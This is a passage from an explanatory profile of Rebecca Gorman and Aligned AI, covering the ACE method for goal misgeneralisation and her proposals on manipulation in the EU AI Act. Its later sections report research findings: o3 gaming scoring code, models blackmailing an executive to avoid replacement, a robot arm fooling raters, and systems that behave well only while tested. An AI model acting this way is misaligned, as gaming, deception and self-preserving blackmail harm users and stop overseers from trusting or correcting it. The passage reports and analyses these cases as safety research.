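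Their alternative adds an opponent that picks the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible result, a shortfall known as regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the opponent keeps moving the cheese away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if an agent's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the lowest possible, its reward is within that same margin of the best possible under any mix of the available levels. In their experiments, agents trained with practical regret-based methods misgeneralised less than agents trained the ordinary way, but still failed sometimes.

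The regret method's guarantee depends on a reliable reward in the unusual levels, which ACE doesn't require. A designer who has only unlabelled recordings of unusual cases therefore can't use the regret method, but one who can simulate those cases and score them correctly has little need for ACE.

### What the company published about ACE in 2025

Armstrong's online announcement included a second demonstration. The training images showed smiling faces with a red bar underneath and frowning faces with a blue one, and he reported that ACE had separated expression from colour. One reader asked how this could work without a lot of earlier training, and how the company knew the choice was between smiles and colours.

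Two years later, *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), with Gorman again a co-author, gave a partial answer. It describes a version of ACE for classifiers that sort images or text into two groups. In one test, two classifiers learn to correctly label pictures of land birds on land and waterbirds on water. ACE then gives them unlabelled pictures, some of which show a bird against the wrong background, and trains them to disagree about a few of them.

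Suppose there are 1,000 unlabelled pictures and the designer assumes that at least 10% are mismatched. In the simplest version, ACE finds the 50 pictures most likely to make the first classifier answer "land bird" and the second "waterbird", and the 50 most likely to get the reverse answers. It trains both classifiers to give those answers more confidently, leaves the other 900 pictures alone, and repeats the process as the classifiers change. If this works, one classifier ends up classifying by the bird and the other by the background. A person can then pick the right one with a few labelled examples.

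The assumed share of mismatches makes a big difference. On a version of the bird test in which a few training pictures already broke the pattern, Daniels and colleagues measured accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background:

| Method | Accuracy on the hardest group |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 51.1% |
| ACE, assuming at least 10% mismatched | 53.9% |
| DivDis, a similar method | 67.7% |
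| ACE, assuming at least 50% mismatched | 70.9% |

ACE does far better than ordinary training and about as well as DivDis with a good setting, but it barely helps with a poor one. Daniels and colleagues offer a way to estimate the setting from unlabelled data, though they admit their threshold is somewhat ad hoc.

They also concede that two classifiers can learn to disagree over some unrelated feature and still label the training data correctly, which was the point behind the reader's question about smiles. The same risk applies to the pictures in CoinRun, because a person who sees the character touching a coin will assume that the reward function is about coins, when it might be responding to something else in the image.

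Lee and colleagues introduced DivDis in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, and it takes the same two-stage approach as ACE. In the CoinRun paper, the team cites DivDis and says that, to its knowledge, nobody had applied diversification to reinforcement learning before. This claim to be first is narrower than the one in the press release and much easier to defend. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, a separate study of diversification methods, found them highly sensitive to the unlabelled data they receive.

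The 2025 paper also includes a test where nobody has to choose between the two classifiers. The task was to detect whether an AI had tampered with the measurements of its own work, and the researchers knew that tampering happens only when the real outcome is bad. So when the classifiers disagree, the researchers want the one that reports a bad outcome. ACE did well here without labels from the tampered cases, although a rival method that looked for evidence of tampering did better. Armstrong's unpublished methods may have relied on similar background knowledge. There is no such clue in CoinRun about whether the coin or the wall is the goal.

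### Replication and a doubt about the problem

No independent team appears to have repeated the CoinRun experiment. The 2025 paper is not an independent replication, because it contains no games and Aligned AI paid for part of the work. The paper still lists ACE as "patent pending", two years after Gorman told Kahn the same thing.

Other researchers seem to have taken little notice of the result. In 2024 Trinh and colleagues believed they were the first to study whether asking for help could reduce goal misgeneralisation. They may not have known about ACE, or they may have thought that asking once about the goal was too different from repeatedly asking for the next move. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues reviewed recent remedies in 2025, they mentioned Trinh's work and a method that describes the task to the agent in words, but not ACE.

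Another reader of Armstrong's announcement doubted that the problem would matter much in dangerous systems. The reader argued that an AI clever enough to do science would notice that "coin" and "right" both fit its experience, and would run an experiment or ask someone. An AI that couldn't do this, in the reader's view, would be too limited to pose much of a threat. But an AI that notices the ambiguity may still pursue the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI scheduler that learned before the pandemic to book restaurant tables. It knows that its user would now prefer a video call, but it tries to talk her into the restaurant anyway.

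## Gorman on AI risk, regulation and the UK

In September 2023, Mizroch asked Gorman about existential risk on The Dejargonizer. He said he could see how a self-driving car might kill someone, but not how such accidents add up to "an AI nuclear Armageddon". Gorman replied that one thing people fear is an AI with interests counter to ours, which knows what we want and doesn't care. Shah's imagined scheduler, which knows what its user wants and ignores it, is an example. Gorman said Aligned AI wasn't working on that because "that's not a problem that we have today".

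Gorman worried about an AI that is trying to obey. People might give it a huge amount of power, perhaps to make synthetic viruses or explosives, or to control bulldozers and drones. In a situation nobody prepared it for, it could then misunderstand what they want and do terrible harm, without any malice or agenda of its own.

### The paperclip factory

Her example was a well-known thought experiment. Someone tells an AI to make lots of paperclips, and it turns all the humans and the Earth into paperclips because the person forgot to rule that out.

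This AI understands what a paperclip is, but the order it was given left out everything the author took for granted. Gorman then described a possibility she called "more concerning" and closer to "where we're headed today". In this case, people give a sensible order without realising that training has taught the AI different concepts from the ones they intended. A better-written order could in principle prevent the first failure but not the second, because the second AI would read the extra sentences with the same faulty concepts.

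Gorman argues that until an AI can tell what a human being is and what harm is, "most of the time at least", people can only restrict its power so that it doesn't hurt anyone by accident. Once it roughly knows what harm is, she says, they can tell it not to harm anyone and it can behave safely.

The advice to restrict power is sensible, but "most of the time" is a low standard for a machine that can make viruses. In May 2023 Gorman had worried about a chatbot filter that missed 3% of toxic messages, though far less was at stake. More powerful systems should presumably meet a higher standard, but she didn't say so to Mizroch.

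### The Cambridge Union debate

On 12 October 2023, about three weeks after the podcast came out, Gorman spoke at the Cambridge Union for the motion "This House Believes Artificial Intelligence Is An Existential Threat". She was the second speaker for the proposition, according to the Cambridge Union's video of her speech, *Rebecca Gorman* (2023). The first was Connor Leahy, founder and chief executive of the alignment start-up Conjecture, according to the Cambridge Union's *Connor Leahy* (2023).

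The speech has no published transcript. A viewer's comment under the video lists six points from it, but an anonymous summary isn't reliable enough to establish what she argued. The Union's introduction to the debate mentions "a malicious superintelligence", the kind of AI she had just told Mizroch she wasn't addressing. Her argument about obedient AI that misunderstands its orders would support the motion equally well, since such an AI can also be an existential threat.

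### Can an AI understand and still disobey?

A month before the podcast, Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023) defined a deceptive AI system in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* as one that acts against its user's intentions while pretending to share them. Their example is a simulated robot arm that people trained, by rating its attempts, to pick up a ball. The arm learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera, which looked like a successful grasp.

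That fits what she told Mizroch. The raters rewarded the arm for appearing to grasp, so it learned to do that. The paper also describes systems that recognise when someone is testing them, stop their unwanted behaviour, and resume it afterwards. This example is harder to reconcile with her remark, but it comes from a collection of stories about digital evolution, in which programs can develop this behaviour without any idea of what the experimenters want, because the programs that have it survive. The paper's definition of intent doesn't require human-like reasoning either, so Gorman could call a system deceptive in August and say in September that AI doesn't know what we want without contradicting herself.

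Two reports from 2025 are much harder to reconcile with the interview. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described how OpenAI's o3 sometimes got high scores on programming tasks by exploiting the scoring code instead of solving the problem. When METR asked o3 whether this was what the user intended, it answered no all ten times.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* put 16 models from several developers into fictional companies. In one test, the model could read company emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Models from other developers also tried blackmail, and some acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was unethical. Telling the models not to use personal information as leverage made blackmail less common but did not stop it.

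Some of this could still be misunderstanding. In many of the blackmail runs, the company had given the model a goal that the executive's plans threatened, so the model may have been too zealous in doing what it thought was its job, like the paperclip factory. It may also have treated the contrived story as fiction. But some models resorted to blackmail even when the only threat was replacement and there was no conflict over goals, which zeal for the job explains less well.

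The o3 result is the harder one for Gorman. She could answer that training taught o3 the wrong thing, since it rewarded passing tests rather than helping users. That is probably right, but the error was in o3's goal. o3 had the concept, since it could state what the user wanted.

So her distinction fairly described most AI in 2023 but no longer did by 2025. Her condition for trusting AI with more power was that it understand what a human being is and what harm is. Language models now roughly meet that condition, yet some still cheat and blackmail in tests. These results weaken her safety rule more than her company's research, because goal misgeneralisation, the subject of the CoinRun paper, already allows for a system that competently pursues the wrong goal.

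### Does safer also mean more capable?

Gorman told Mizroch that her company makes AI "safer and therefore more usable". She said safety makes it possible to use new technologies, so in her view a company doesn't have to choose between a safe product and a good one. For example, a hospital can't use a lung detector that finds only chest drains, and a firm won't let a chatbot talk to customers if it insults them.

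The British government has made much the same argument. Its July 2025 press release, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, called trust one of the largest barriers to adopting AI and said that solving alignment would remove it.

The objection is that making AI generalise better also makes it more capable, which brings dangerous systems closer. Some of what Gorman told Mizroch supports this argument. She pointed out that a child learns to talk from far less language than ChatGPT needed, and said AI is inefficient because it fails to interpret feedback correctly. If concept extrapolation fixed that, developers could train stronger systems on less data. The company also advertised its CoinRun result as a step towards "agentic AI", meaning AI that acts on its own.

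How much this matters depends on what the method improves. The standard CoinRun agent could already run and jump, and ACE mainly changed what it was running towards. Correcting an agent's goal adds less to its raw capability than improving its learning would, and the worst combination is an AI with strong skills and the wrong goal. But the robot that can pick up any cup in any room is more capable, whoever builds it.

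Gorman's rule is that people should restrict an AI's power until it understands them, so every success for her company is also a reason to relax the restrictions. This is fine if the AI has learned the right concepts and goals, but if it has only passed the available tests, the improvement has made things more dangerous. According to *Rebecca Gorman*, a promotional biography from AI Speakers Agency, she warns in her talks against letting capability get ahead of safety, so she evidently doesn't think the two always rise together.

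### What she proposed for the EU AI Act

According to the London Futurists show notes, Gorman has advised the EU, the UN, the OECD and the UK Parliament on AI governance. Searches found no record of her giving evidence to Parliament or holding a role at the UN, the EU or the OECD. She may have advised them privately, or "advised" may overstate her involvement.

Gorman and Armstrong co-wrote *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act* with Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), criticising the first draft of the Act. The draft banned AI that manipulates people through "subliminal techniques" or exploits vulnerable individuals, if physical or psychological harm could result. Gorman and her colleagues wanted the law to cover more kinds of influence and vulnerability, as well as harm to people's time and to their right to an unmanipulated opinion.

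A post on the OECD's AI website, *The EU’s AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, follows that paper closely. It objects to platforms calling people's behaviour their "preferences", because a recovering alcoholic who looks at drinks doesn't want to be offered any. Armstrong's phone-checking example, from the talk where Gorman met him, raises the same worry. The post also recommends regulating any experiment that materially changes people's behaviour without their informed consent, and suggests ethical review like that for medical research. That would be a big change for companies that constantly test one version of a page against another.

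The speakers' agency says Gorman contributed an article on the Act to the OECD's blog, and this post may be that article. A second post, *Vague concepts in the EU AI Act will not protect citizens*, follows the August 2023 paper just as closely. Both posts carry a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own, so writing for the site does not amount to advising the OECD.

By August 2023 the European Parliament had added "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to the ban. Franklin and colleagues welcomed the aim but complained that the key terms were undefined. "Personality traits", for instance, appeared six times without a definition. They preferred "psychological traits", which would also cover how suggestible someone is, or how easily the layout of choices sways them.

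Their most interesting proposal was to protect preferences as well as behaviour. A video site learns what someone likes and changes what it shows them. This changes what they watch, which changes what they like. The site then learns the new preference and adjusts again. Harmful behaviour may come long after the change in taste, so a law that covers only behaviour could miss the cause.

They also tried to say when a technique is manipulative, borrowing a test from other researchers:

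- **Incentive:** changing the person increases the system's reward in training.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as if it were planning how its action will affect some objective.
- **Covertness:** the person doesn't know how the system is trying to change them.

They admit that covertness is an imperfect sign, because a guilt trip can work on someone who sees exactly what is happening.

Their definition of an "informed decision" is less convincing because it requires "full comprehension" of the relevant information, the possible outcomes and the alternatives. Hardly anyone understands that much when buying a phone, let alone when choosing a career. A regulator who applied the definition literally would find uninformed decisions everywhere, with or without manipulation.

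### What the Act says now

The final text of 2024, as printed by the Council of the EU, went their way on some points and not on others.

| Point | What the papers wanted | What the Act says |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Techniques | More than subliminal ones | Also covers purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques |
| What the law protects | Preferences as well as behaviour | Behaviour |
| Vulnerabilities | All psychological traits | Age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation |
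| Harm | Include lost time and autonomy | "Significant harm" |
| Therapy | A licensing regime for AI that claims the exemption | No exemption in the ban itself |

The law moved away from their position on vulnerabilities. Parliament's 2023 version of this ban at least mentioned personality traits, but the final version doesn't.

Franklin and colleagues had worried that a company might use the therapeutic exemption to escape the ban by writing "therapeutic purposes" into its terms of service. The final ban omits that exemption. Instead, Recital 29 of the EU AI Act, part of the introductory text that helps explain the law, says the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment that meets medical standards, for example on explicit consent. This looks harder to abuse than the earlier exemption.

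Recital 29 also narrows the gap over preferences, since it covers harms that build up over time and techniques people notice but can't resist. The European Commission's guidelines go further, extending "subliminal techniques" to those that influence how people form values and opinions, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank. This is close to the broad definition Gorman and her co-authors recommended. The guidelines also supply some of the missing definitions and allow the general ban on manipulation to cover people whose vulnerability isn't on the list.

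Even so, the threshold is high. The technique must materially distort someone's behaviour, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. If a video site spent a year making a viewer angrier about politics, the change in the viewer's preferences would not be enough by itself. Someone would have to connect it to a decision and then to significant harm, which is the difficulty Gorman's papers predicted.

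It's impossible to say whether the papers influenced the law. The 2022 paper came out before Parliament broadened the ban, but according to the first OECD post, other critics were asking for the same change.

Lawmakers could still add preferences. The ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, and the Act requires the Commission to consider each year whether the list of banned practices needs to change. The list has already grown to include AI that generates non-consensual sexual images, under a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced.

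### Oxford's shortage of funders

Gorman has said much less about Britain. When EnSpire Oxford asked what was good and bad about being an entrepreneur in Oxfordshire, she praised the "great intellectual environment" but said it had fewer founders and funders than London or Silicon Valley. She had funded her ideas through bootstrapping (building a company on its founders' own money and its sales) and angel investment. She answered "No" when asked whether any awards, grants or competitions for her sector had helped.

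She also said that investors had made advances toward her after expressing interest in the company, and that her response includes refusing to work with them. A shortage of funders makes it harder to replace the investors she turns away.

In July 2025 the AI Security Institute, a British government body, launched the Alignment Project to pay for research into making AI behave as intended. The UK government put the fund at over £15 million, with backers that include Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. It offers three kinds of support:

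- grants of up to £1 million for researchers
- up to £5 million in cloud-computing credits from Amazon
- venture capital from private funders for companies that sell alignment methods

One full-sized grant would have been worth more than the $730,000 that Aligned AI raised in 2023. The venture capital comes closer to addressing the shortage Gorman described, since it is meant for businesses like hers. But it comes from private investors, who still have to decide whether a company is worth backing. The announcement doesn't include the amount they will invest or the names of any start-ups, so it is unclear from the announcement whether Aligned AI has benefited.
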